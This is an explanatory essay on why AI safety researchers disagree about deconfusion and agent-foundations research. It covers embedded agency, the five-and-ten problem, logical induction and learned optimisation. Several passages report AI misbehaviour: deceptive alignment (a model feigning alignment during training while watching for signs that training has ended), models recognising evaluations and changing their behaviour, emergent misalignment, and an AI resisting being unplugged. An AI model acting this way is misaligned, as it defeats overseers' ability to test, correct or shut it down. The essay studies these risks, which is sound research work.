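# Why some AI safety researchers value deconfusion research on agency and others doubt it

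## What do "deconfusion" and "agency" mean in AI safety?

Deconfusion research on agency is AI safety research into what words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimisation" refer to. The methods are mostly mathematical and philosophical. Researchers do this work because they expect that someone will one day have to rely on these ideas to keep a very powerful AI system safe. The organisation most closely identified with it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that published its first research agenda on the subject in 2014. Some supporters believe that nobody can make powerful AI safe while the basic ideas stay confused. Other safety researchers doubt this and expect more from studying and modifying the AI systems that companies are building.

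Both groups want alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Their main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some definitions of alignment demand more than others. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, a survey of this debate, Rice and Manheim (2022) ask for highly capable systems that produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A developer can test behaviour directly, but a claim about a system's goals presupposes that the system has goals and that someone can say what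 they are. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who use the word often disagree about what sort of thing they are trying to align, as well as what properties it should end up with.

An agent is a system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions in pursuit of goals, and agency is whatever makes that description fit. People are agents and rocks are not, but thermostats and companies are harder to classify. Engineers usually use a simpler definition, which *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives as a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly with a reward signal. Casper and colleagues define an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. That definition is good enough for deciding which products need extra safeguards, but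 it leaves "plan" and "goal" undefined, and those are among the words that the theorists want explained.

### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, set out the idea of deconfusion in a research update (2018). He said that deconfusing a topic means making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His main example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen after subtracting infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood infinity better than they had, not because he was a better mathematician but because he had learned the more coherent concepts that later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, had worked out.

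Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over on either side. If one adds eight new objects to the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the enlarged collection still pairs off with the original: the new objects match 0 to 7, and each old number *n* matches *n* + 8. So 8 plus this kind of infinity is the same infinity. But "infinity minus infinity" is no particular number, because removing infinitely many things from an infinite collection can leave eight, none, or infinitely many, depending on which things one removes. Once somebody had found the right definition, an ordinary student could learn it. Soares puts a lot of weight on this, since it means that a few people can become less confused and then pass the result on.

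He also gives an example from AI risk. He writes that conversations about it in 1998 tended to go in circles, and that even serious thinkers, including people who later became his colleagues, said things that now sound confused. The remarks he lists include that intelligence is an incoherent concept, that the economy is already superintelligent, and "anyhow, we could just unplug it". He also lists the claims that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would be smart enough to see that it shouldn't, and that nothing could be dangerously smarter than humans because humans are Turing-complete (able in principle to carry out any computation).

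The trouble with the unplugging remark is that a system can usually do more towards its goal while it is running than after someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to stop people from reaching the plug. This is easy to state now, but seeing it took years of argument, though no theorem. Soares says that a 14-year-old can now skip the confused stage by reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Soares chose the list himself, and a reader might think that one or two of the items are defensible opinions rather than nonsense. But even Rohin Shah, a safety researcher and a persistent critic of MIRI's technical programme, agreed in 2020 that clearing up the unplugging remark had been important.

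Deconfusion can end in exact mathematics, as it did with infinity, or in a better argument in plain English. Much of the disagreement about deconfusion research on agency is over which of these to expect.

### What is confusing about agency

Soares illustrates the present confusion with game-playing programs. Nobody needs to worry that Deep Blue (chess) or AlphaGo (Go) will take over the world, however much computing power they get. One intuitive reason is that they reason about a board and not about the world, but it is unclear what reasoning about the world means. It can't require considering the true laws of physics as a possibility, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without suspecting that it obeys equations. Perhaps it means having an internal model that is a small representation of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of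 spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares has no answer, and he suspects that these questions are themselves confused.

One might hope to find the answer in the standard theory of rational choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that this theory leaves out the hard part, because it puts the agent outside its environment. They explain with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing inside his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, which is not in the game. For Alexei the world is a function *f* that takes an action and returns a score, and choosing well means finding the action with the highest score:

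$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} f(a)$$

The most complete theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter, simpler programs count for more, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer of any size could run it exactly. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic" because the agent and its environment are made of different stuff.

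Emmy, their other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller, so there is no sharp line between her and the world. She is smaller than the world and cannot hold a full model of it. She can think about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Embedded agency is the study of agents in her position, which includes every real agent, human or machine.

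A small calculation shows how the textbook method can break down. Suppose Emmy understands her own workings so well that she is certain she will not take action *B*. She still wants to know how *B* would have turned out, since otherwise she can't tell whether her actual choice is any good. The usual way to find the probability of an outcome *O* given *B* is to divide by the probability of *B*:

$$P(O \mid B) = \frac{P(O \text{ and } B)}{P(B)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

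The formula gives no value for the option she wants to compare, yet people choose between options every day. Demski and Garrabrant complain that no theory explains what an embedded agent is doing when it chooses well.

They divide the subject into four problem areas, the same ones under which Garrabrant had sorted most of the institute's work in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018):

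- Decision theory is the problem of saying what makes one action better than another when the agent's choice is just one more fact about the world it belongs to.
- Embedded world-models is the problem of how an agent can represent a world that is too large to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or turn itself into one, and still trust the result with its goals.
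- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from acquiring separate aims and working at cross purposes with the whole.

Robust delegation has the clearest link to AI safety, since people who build an AGI smarter than themselves would be delegating to a more intelligent agent. Subsystem alignment is relevant because a developer who searches a huge space of possible programs for one that performs well may end up with a program that itself pursues a goal, somewhat different from the one the developer intended. Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four areas overlap and are aspects of one problem.

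### Agent foundations and applied safety research

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research, done for the sake of AI safety, into what agents are and how they reason. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his own work in the field as trying to understand a real-world phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical, or arguably philosophical, methods. In the debates of 2017 to 2022, MIRI's programme usually went by an older name, "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). MIRI's Rob Bensinger, whom Rice and Manheim quote, said that its aim was a "less brittle understanding of intelligence and optimization", and that researchers pursue it by analysing cases where the traditional formal models of agents break down. Emmy's predicament includes several such cases.

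Agent foundations is one way of doing deconfusion, and a researcher can value deconfusion while doubting this approach. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had criticised HRAD, took that position in 2020. He wrote that he was very excited about conceptual and deconfusion work in general, and hoped it would lead to imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence. But he doubted that precise technical research was the way to reach them, and wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Shah similarly praised clearing up the unplugging remark, which he said was directly about the safety of AGI, but current HRAD work seemed to him to be about things further away. Someone who accepts everything Soares says about infinity may therefore still need a separate argument for studying agents with theorems.

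Applied safety research is safety work on machine-learning systems that already exist or that developers are about to build. Much of it consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluations have recently become harder because some leading models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not think its tests could give reliable evidence of alignment. Other researchers monitor a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes in ordinary language, for signs of deception. Others do what *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability. They apply simple tools for reading or altering a network's internal activity to particular safety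 problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

The largest applied effort is the work that training teams at most AI companies routinely do to adjust their models' outputs. Arb Research estimates that this effort has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", a rough figure from a survey that involved about two hours of work on each entry.

Applied researchers also use words like "goal" and "deception", but an experiment often needs only a working definition that specifies what to count. Altair agrees that researchers can usefully experiment on existing models to learn how to interpret them or in what ways they are dangerous, and he regards his own work as one of many jobs that AI safety needs. In 2018, Soares took the harsher view that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI that works on similar principles too opaque to align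 in practice.

### The strong and weak forms of the disagreement

Altair's modest claim and Soares's harsher one need different replies, and participants have not always distinguished them. Issa Rice, posting as riceissa (2020), tried to do so in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*. In its strong form, the disagreement is about priority. Some people think HRAD is the most important kind of technical alignment research and that things will go very badly if the field under-invests in it. Others find it significantly less promising than alternatives such as methods for aligning machine-learning systems directly. An intermediate view is that HRAD is about as promising as the alternatives.

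The weak form of the disagreement is about whether the work is worth doing at all. Rice and Manheim call the case in favour "incidental utility". They give the example of Wei Dai, who has argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that flawed decision procedures would cause in an AI, without claiming that it beats other research. Some people reject even this weak claim. Dai himself has worried that such research might advance AI capabilities, and gave that as a reason for giving up decision theory. An anonymous commenter on Altair's essay, who claimed no expertise in AI safety, thought that agent foundations doesn't make sense. But Rice and Manheim found wide agreement among the people involved that a portfolio of approaches is valuable, and the weak claim is little more than that this work belongs in the portfolio.

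The strong claim would decide where most of the money and researchers should go, and it is harder to establish. Its defenders have to show both that a better understanding of agency would help people align an AGI and that applied research is unlikely to succeed without it. Critics can attack either part, but their objections may not address what matters to the other side. Ngo admitted that he had criticised HRAD a couple of times and later realised that its researchers could have accepted his objections without changing their minds.

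## What does deconfusion work on agency produce?

In its 2018 research update, MIRI listed conceptual progress it thought it had contributed to, from plain-language arguments, such as the case that AI accidents are a serious risk, to mathematical results about programs that cooperate with one another. MIRI did not claim that any of this gives engineers more power. It conceded that people must for now judge the deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what it lets anyone do. Judging the work therefore requires going through some of the results.

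### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how an agent that reasons correctly about itself can end up taking the five.

Replacing probabilities with proofs might seem to spare Emmy, their embedded agent, her division by zero. So imagine two short programs, each with access to the other's code. The world program pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent program spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some statement of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

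$$(\text{agent takes 5} \rightarrow \text{payoff is } x) \text{ and } (\text{agent takes 10} \rightarrow \text{payoff is } y)$$

If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks sensible, since the agent takes the five only if it has proved that five pays better, and five doesn't pay better.

The problem starts with the arrow, which stands for the logician's "if ... then". An "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "If the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0" is true whenever the agent does not take the 10. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

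The argument also needs a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable" in some formal system of axioms and rules. One might expect the system to be able to prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for every *P*, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

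Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if it takes 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose that *P* is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The agent has not taken the ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 3 relied only on the code of the two programs, which means that the agent can go through the same reasoning and prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
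5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

Step 6 no longer depends on the supposition in step 1. The agent has made no logical mistake, and every statement it proved is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten is worth nothing, which is true only because it takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the ten by default.

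Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly, because their program treats the two bills differently. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and take whichever bill the proof showed to be better. In the simple world above, this agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But a spurious proof can be short too, and it hardly gets longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Replacing the world program with a more complicated one that provably does the same thing makes the shortest proof spurious again.

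A little uncertainty about its own actions often doesn't solve an agent's problem, although people often suggest that real agents are never certain what they will do because hardware can fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still have the same trouble when it reasons about that 95% case. Uncertainty can also produce absurd expectations. Suppose an agent nearly always goes left, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. The agent then has a well-defined but bad reason for never going right.

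Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, works better because the agent can learn from the results. But an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken consistently. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may miss a one-off random theft or not think it worth punishing, but would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. From random trials, the applicant would wrongly learn that stealing doesn't affect their chances of getting the job.

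*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a more direct fix, which it credits to earlier work. If the agent finds a proof that it will take a given action, it must be willing to take a different one. A proof that it would take the five would lead it to take the ten, making the proof's conclusion false. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, which blocks the spurious argument. This solves the problem of the two bills, but it doesn't explain what makes one claim about an untaken action right and another wrong.

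That account is still missing. One could fairly blame the agent's design rather than anyone's understanding of agency, since the agent treats a logical "if" as though it described consequences. But it is hard to say what the agent should use instead. Demski and Garrabrant consider that there may be no correct answer, because whoever sets up a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and an agent inside the world can't observe where that division lies. They still think there is something to explain, because people take the ten without difficulty. They value the example because the confusion remains even when the agent knows everything about a very simple world, not because they expect future machines to lose money this way.

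Löb's theorem causes problems beyond this toy case. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency, but they don't address how an agent should compare its options.

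### Logical induction

Standard probability theory makes the five-and-ten problem hard to escape, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that follows the theory and knows its own code must already know what it will do. Real reasoners need time to work things out and are unsure until they do. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) tried to define what makes this kind of uncertainty reasonable.

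Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A person who has never computed the digit might put the chance at 10%. But if the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and under the laws of probability a statement cannot be less probable than something that implies it. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. Researchers had since drawn up many lists of criteria for good reasoning about unproven mathematics, but it was unclear what would count as a solution.

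Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the lists with a single criterion, which they explain in terms of a stock market. For every mathematical statement there is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices. If it gives a statement a probability of 50% today, anyone can buy or sell that share from it today for 50 cents. Meanwhile a slow process keeps proving theorems, one after another. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if, roughly:

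No efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount of money earns unlimited profit from these prices over time.

"Efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the computation time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

A reasoner that priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for digit after digit would fail the criterion. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 50 cents and paying out 10 cents on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, by an average of 40 cents a share, and the trader could keep the risk down by starting with small bets. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner's price has to settle near 10 cents, provided that no fast method can tell which of the digits are 7s.

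By the same kind of argument, the reasoner has to respect logical relationships between statements before it can tell whether those statements are true. For example, the claims that a certain program will output 0 and that it will output 1 can't both be true. If the reasoner prices both at $1, a trader can sell one share of each for $2 and will never owe more than $1. A trader who can recognise such pairs could do this with one program after another, so the reasoner has to learn that the two prices should add up to no more than $1, even if running the programs would take far too long.

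Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many of the properties on the old lists follow from the criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, and it learns to predict many patterns of truth and falsehood long before the slow process proves them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Unlike AIXI, this algorithm could in principle run on an ordinary computer.

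The criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that someone who violates those laws will accept a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. Avoiding every such set is too demanding for a reasoner with limited time, because finding the bets may take an impossible amount of calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that nobody can exploit the reasoner with bets that an efficient algorithm could find. This seems to me the real conceptual gain, because it gives "rational" a meaning for a reasoner that has not finished thinking.

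The algorithm's inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently. It behaves well only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that takes, and the criterion permits any finite number of mistakes along the way. It also makes no decisions, including what to think about next, so it doesn't settle which bill Emmy should take. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents without complete logical knowledge may still run into the five-and-ten problem. Some critics have the more basic objection that logical induction describes an ideal with no bearing on real minds.

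MIRI presents the result as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, not a full answer to how such reasoning works. But on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), it rated its 2016 progress on embedded world-models, the area that includes uncertainty about logic, a 5. It rated its 2017 progress in the same area a 2. MIRI bases these scores mainly on each year's most important result, so one big theorem can account for a high score.

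### Selection and control

Some of the work is conceptual rather than mathematical. Soares wrote in MIRI's 2018 update that, if pressed on what he meant by "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that this measure conflates two kinds of process, because "space of possibilities" means something different in each.

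Selection compares many candidates and keeps a good one. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, is an example. It constructs a candidate, such as a particular setting of a neural network's internal numbers, gets a score for it and tries again. Bad candidates do no harm, because only the final output matters. Control means acting once, in one situation. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers using sensors and fins. It can't try a thousand paths and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns are available later.

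An observer can measure the performance of a selection process fairly objectively by comparing its output with a random candidate. For the missile, it is much less clear what to compare. The paths it did not take are hypothetical, so any measure depends on what the observer thinks would have happened otherwise, which is the question the five-and-ten agent got wrong. The missile may also contain no explicit statement of its goal, in which case the observer has to supply one.

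Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller, since it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selection, comparing many possible continuations. Demski says that search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful one. But the search runs on a model of the world, while the success of the resulting action depends on the actual world. Someone who treats selection and control as the same thing may therefore mistake a plan that scores well in the model for one that works. A selection process can also produce controllers, as when evolution produces animals that control their surroundings.

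Demski has no exact definition of the difference between selection and control. He considers saying that selection gets perfect feedback on every option, but training a neural network often involves imperfect feedback and still looks like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He prefers to say that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Evolution doesn't fit this well, because it is clearly selection but never reaches a final result. He ends by saying that he is probably "still somewhat confused."

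The essay is an example of partial deconfusion. Its readers can notice a mistake they might have made before, and can ask which sort of "optimiser" they are dealing with. One commenter with training in numerical optimisation and control systems was pleased to see the distinction, but doubted that it helps anyone predict much. He pointed out that a robot built on one mental strategy can imitate a robot built on another, so knowing how a system works inside may not narrow down what it will do. He thought the distinction was more useful for imagining a wider range of things that could happen.

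### Learned optimisation

Demski wrote his essay in response to work that treats only selection as optimisation. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimiser was the person who designed it, since the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

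Training a neural network is a search of this kind, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score on some objective. Usually this produces a system that just does the task, like a bottle cap. But one way to do well at many tasks is to look ahead and plan, so training might produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being the proposed opposite of "meta"). No programmer wrote down its objective, and the programmers know only that pursuing it led to good scores during training.

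They illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The developers reward it for reaching a door:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the training mazes, the two objectives always give the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for a blue door, or it may head for the red objects, navigating as skilfully as it did in training.

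People who build machine-learning systems already knew that a system can do badly when conditions change. Deconfusion work clarified that this can happen in two very different ways. A system that gets lost in a new maze is merely incompetent. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous, and the danger grows as it becomes more capable. Hubinger and colleagues therefore split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than a stand-in for it.

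"Risks from Learned Optimization" also uses human beings as an example. Evolution selects, roughly, for passing on genes, and it produced brains that plan. But people mostly want other things, and some decide not to have children. The paper describes this as an evocative analogy that probably won't survive close scrutiny.

The most worrying possibility that "Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses is deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that training will alter it if it scores badly, and expects this threat to end some day. The system then has a reason to do what its developers want for the time being, to keep its objective intact. Training would stop correcting the objective, because the objective would no longer affect the system's behaviour. The paper also gives reasons why this might not happen. For example,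 pretending takes computation that an honest system could spend on the task, so training that rewards speed would favour honesty. The paper describes its analysis as speculative.

Daniel Filan (2021) questioned their definition on the podcast AXRP, suggesting to Evan Hubinger that it might be easier to define optimisers by behaviour, since training mostly selects for behaviour and nobody at the time could say much about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed about the difficulty, but replied that a system seeking doors and a system seeking red things behave identically in training, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which one they have. Which system training produces depends on the kinds of internal mechanism it tends to favour, and studying that requires a definition that refers to mechanisms.

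Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that this definition leaves out too much. A plant does no internal search and has no explicit target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. A trained system could resemble a very powerful plant, pushing hard towards a bad outcome without planning anything, and the definition would not count it as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote, saying it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

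### Learned optimisation in experiments

Hubinger and colleagues thought that, as of 2019, the research closest to producing mesa-optimisers was a set of experiments in which researchers trained networks to learn new tasks. Groups led by Jane Wang and Yan Duan each claimed to have trained a network that carries out its own learning procedure. Wang's group inferred this from the network's ability to solve very varied problems without retraining. The researchers were trying to get learning inside the network, whereas the worry is that this will happen by accident.

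*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a better-known experiment on unintended results. The researchers trained language models on examples of insecure code, and this narrow training changed how the models answered innocuous questions unrelated to code. Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author Owain Evans, describes the answers as "comically evil".

This supports the general warning that we can't tell from a system's behaviour in training what it will do elsewhere, but it is only an indirect test of learned optimisation. In the maze, the training rewards something harmless and the agent learns a wrong stand-in for it, whereas here the training examples were themselves bad and the bad behaviour spread. Evil answers are also only behaviour, so by Hubinger's own argument we can't tell from them whether the model contains a search or an objective, rather than just a habit of giving such answers.

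The idea of deceptive alignment leads to a more specific prediction, that a deceptive system would look for signs of whether it is still in training. Hubinger and colleagues list some signs it might use, such as whether its surroundings are simulated and whether it has a good opportunity to act against its programmers. Some leading models can now recognise when they are being tested, as Apollo Research's trouble with Claude 4.6 illustrates. Deceptive alignment would probably require this ability, but a model with no hidden objective could learn it too, so its presence falls well short of showing that deceptive alignment has occurred.

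A direct test would require finding the search inside a network and identifying what it is searching for. Hubinger and colleagues asked for interpretability research that could do this. So far the concept has influenced what applied researchers worry about and look for more than it has helped them measure how often training produces optimisers.

### Did learned optimisation come from the agency programme?

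Supporters of agent foundations can make a good case that it did. "Subsystem alignment", one of the four areas of embedded agency, already contained the central idea, and Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that arose by accident in this way would have a reason to look aligned. MIRI had made this a separate research area in its 2018 plans and recommended an introductory text on "optimization daemons", as people then called the problem, though it expected only weak-to-modest progress that year. Hubinger says in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* that he came across the idea of daemons at a MIRI summer programme and began the paper with people he met there. MIRI funded the research, and Garrabrant is one of the paper's five authors.

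But "Risks from Learned Optimization" changed the idea a good deal. Hubinger and his coauthors wrote that the term "daemon" came from discussions of humans and evolution and had misleadingly human connotations, and they hoped to replace it. Their paper discusses training algorithms, objectives and the effects of changes in the data. It describes inner misalignment as one kind of "reward-result gap", a concept Jan Leike and colleagues had introduced in a paper about training AI systems with learned rewards. Hubinger also says his approach differs from that of many people at MIRI. He starts from current machine learning and asks how to align a scaled-up version of it, while they mostly expected that route to fail and looked for another way to build AI. They agreed with him that inner alignment was the main obstacle, but disagreed about how hard it would be to overcome.

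I think the question came from the agency programme, and thinking about machine learning put it in a form that applied researchers could use. Machine-learning researchers might have arrived at the same question without MIRI, given how close Leike's group had come, but we can't know. The argument in the 2019 paper doesn't depend on Löb's theorem or logical induction, so its success is better evidence for careful conceptual work in plain English than for the mathematical part of the programme.

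## Why do some researchers think AI safety depends on it?

Machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction, and MIRI wrote in 2018 that nobody should expect them to. So people who think AI safety depends on understanding agency can't point to systems this research has already made safer. They argue instead from what they expect powerful AI to be like. Their arguments have different premises, so someone could reject one argument and still accept another.

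### Soares on precision

In the same 2018 update, Soares argues roughly as follows:

1. AI that is smarter than people will be extremely good at optimising, which means finding ways to bring about particular outcomes.
2. The more powerful the optimisation, the more precisely somebody has to aim it.
3. Present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" can't support that much precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a lot about safety.
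4. Developers don't need better concepts in order to build AGI.

If he is right on all four points, developers are on course to build something that they don't know how to aim.

Soares supports the last point with the example of evolution, which produced human minds without any model of what it was doing. Developers train neural networks by a similarly blind process, and he thinks they could reach AGI the same way. He also points to the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for, a mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues later used as an analogy.

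Evolution is good evidence that general intelligence can arise without a theory of intelligence. It is weaker evidence that developers will fail to give their systems the goals they intend, because evolution had no intended goals. Developers can at least try to look inside a system, notice that it has the wrong goals, and start again, which evolution could not do with brains.

Soares's main evidence that present concepts are inadequate is his own difficulty in explaining them. He also compares the situation to electromagnetism in Michael Faraday's time. Faraday had mostly correct intuitions but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read these and expressed their content in a few equations, which other people could quickly build on. But Faraday had made a simple electric motor and a generator without the equations, so people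 can sometimes do a lot with ideas they can't state exactly. On the other hand, an inventor whose motor doesn't turn can try again.

Soares also thinks that researchers can't resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. If so, developers couldn't postpone deconfusion research until AGI was close and then make up for lost time by hiring more people.

### The rocket analogy

MIRI's update refers readers to "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes and want to reach the Moon, but nobody has discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Alfonso thinks a pilot should point the craft at the Moon and steer as necessary. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, thinks nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon.

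In the fictional dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth is studying how fast a cannonball would have to travel, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, to circle the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. MIRI studies problems like the five-and-ten problem for the same reason.

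With Newton's mechanics, Beth's problem takes one line. A cannonball moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*, and gravity near the ground supplies an acceleration *g* of about 9.8 metres per second squared. So

$$\frac{v^{2}}{R} = g, \qquad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx 7.9 \text{ km per second}$$

Beth is more convincing to readers of the dialogue than she would be to someone in her own world, because readers know that such an answer exists and she doesn't. This is why critics say the analogy assumes that agency resembles physics. The cannonball is useful to her because one short, exact law governs both cannonballs and rockets. Nobody knows whether any such law governs both a toy agent choosing between banknotes and an AGI. Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness. If it is a large collection of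 untidy tricks, a drastically simplified agent may leave out everything that matters.

Defenders of the dialogue reply that Yudkowsky wrote it to explain his view of the problem, not to prove it correct. MIRI also said in 2018 that most of its staff didn't expect solutions to alignment to be nearly as compact as Maxwell's equations. In a 2016 remark that Rice and Manheim reproduce, Yudkowsky expected usable techniques to have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain, and he expected the complicated mathematics around them not to carry over to real AI. This is a more modest hope than a Newtonian theory of agents, but the less agency resembles physics, the less the cannonball story supports studying toy problems.

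Mechanics was also only part of what people needed to reach the Moon. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that they had to solve a host of other problems, many at least as hard as the theory. And everyone could see the Moon, whereas it is unclear exactly what people would want a powerful AI to aim for. MIRI had allowed for this in an earlier version of the analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which separates choosing a landing site from working out how to get there. So even with a complete theory of how to aim an AI, people would still have to choose a target.

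### The first dangerous attempt

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Alfonso could reasonably say that aeroplane designers learned a great deal from crashes, but in Yudkowsky's view nobody would be left to learn from this mistake. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

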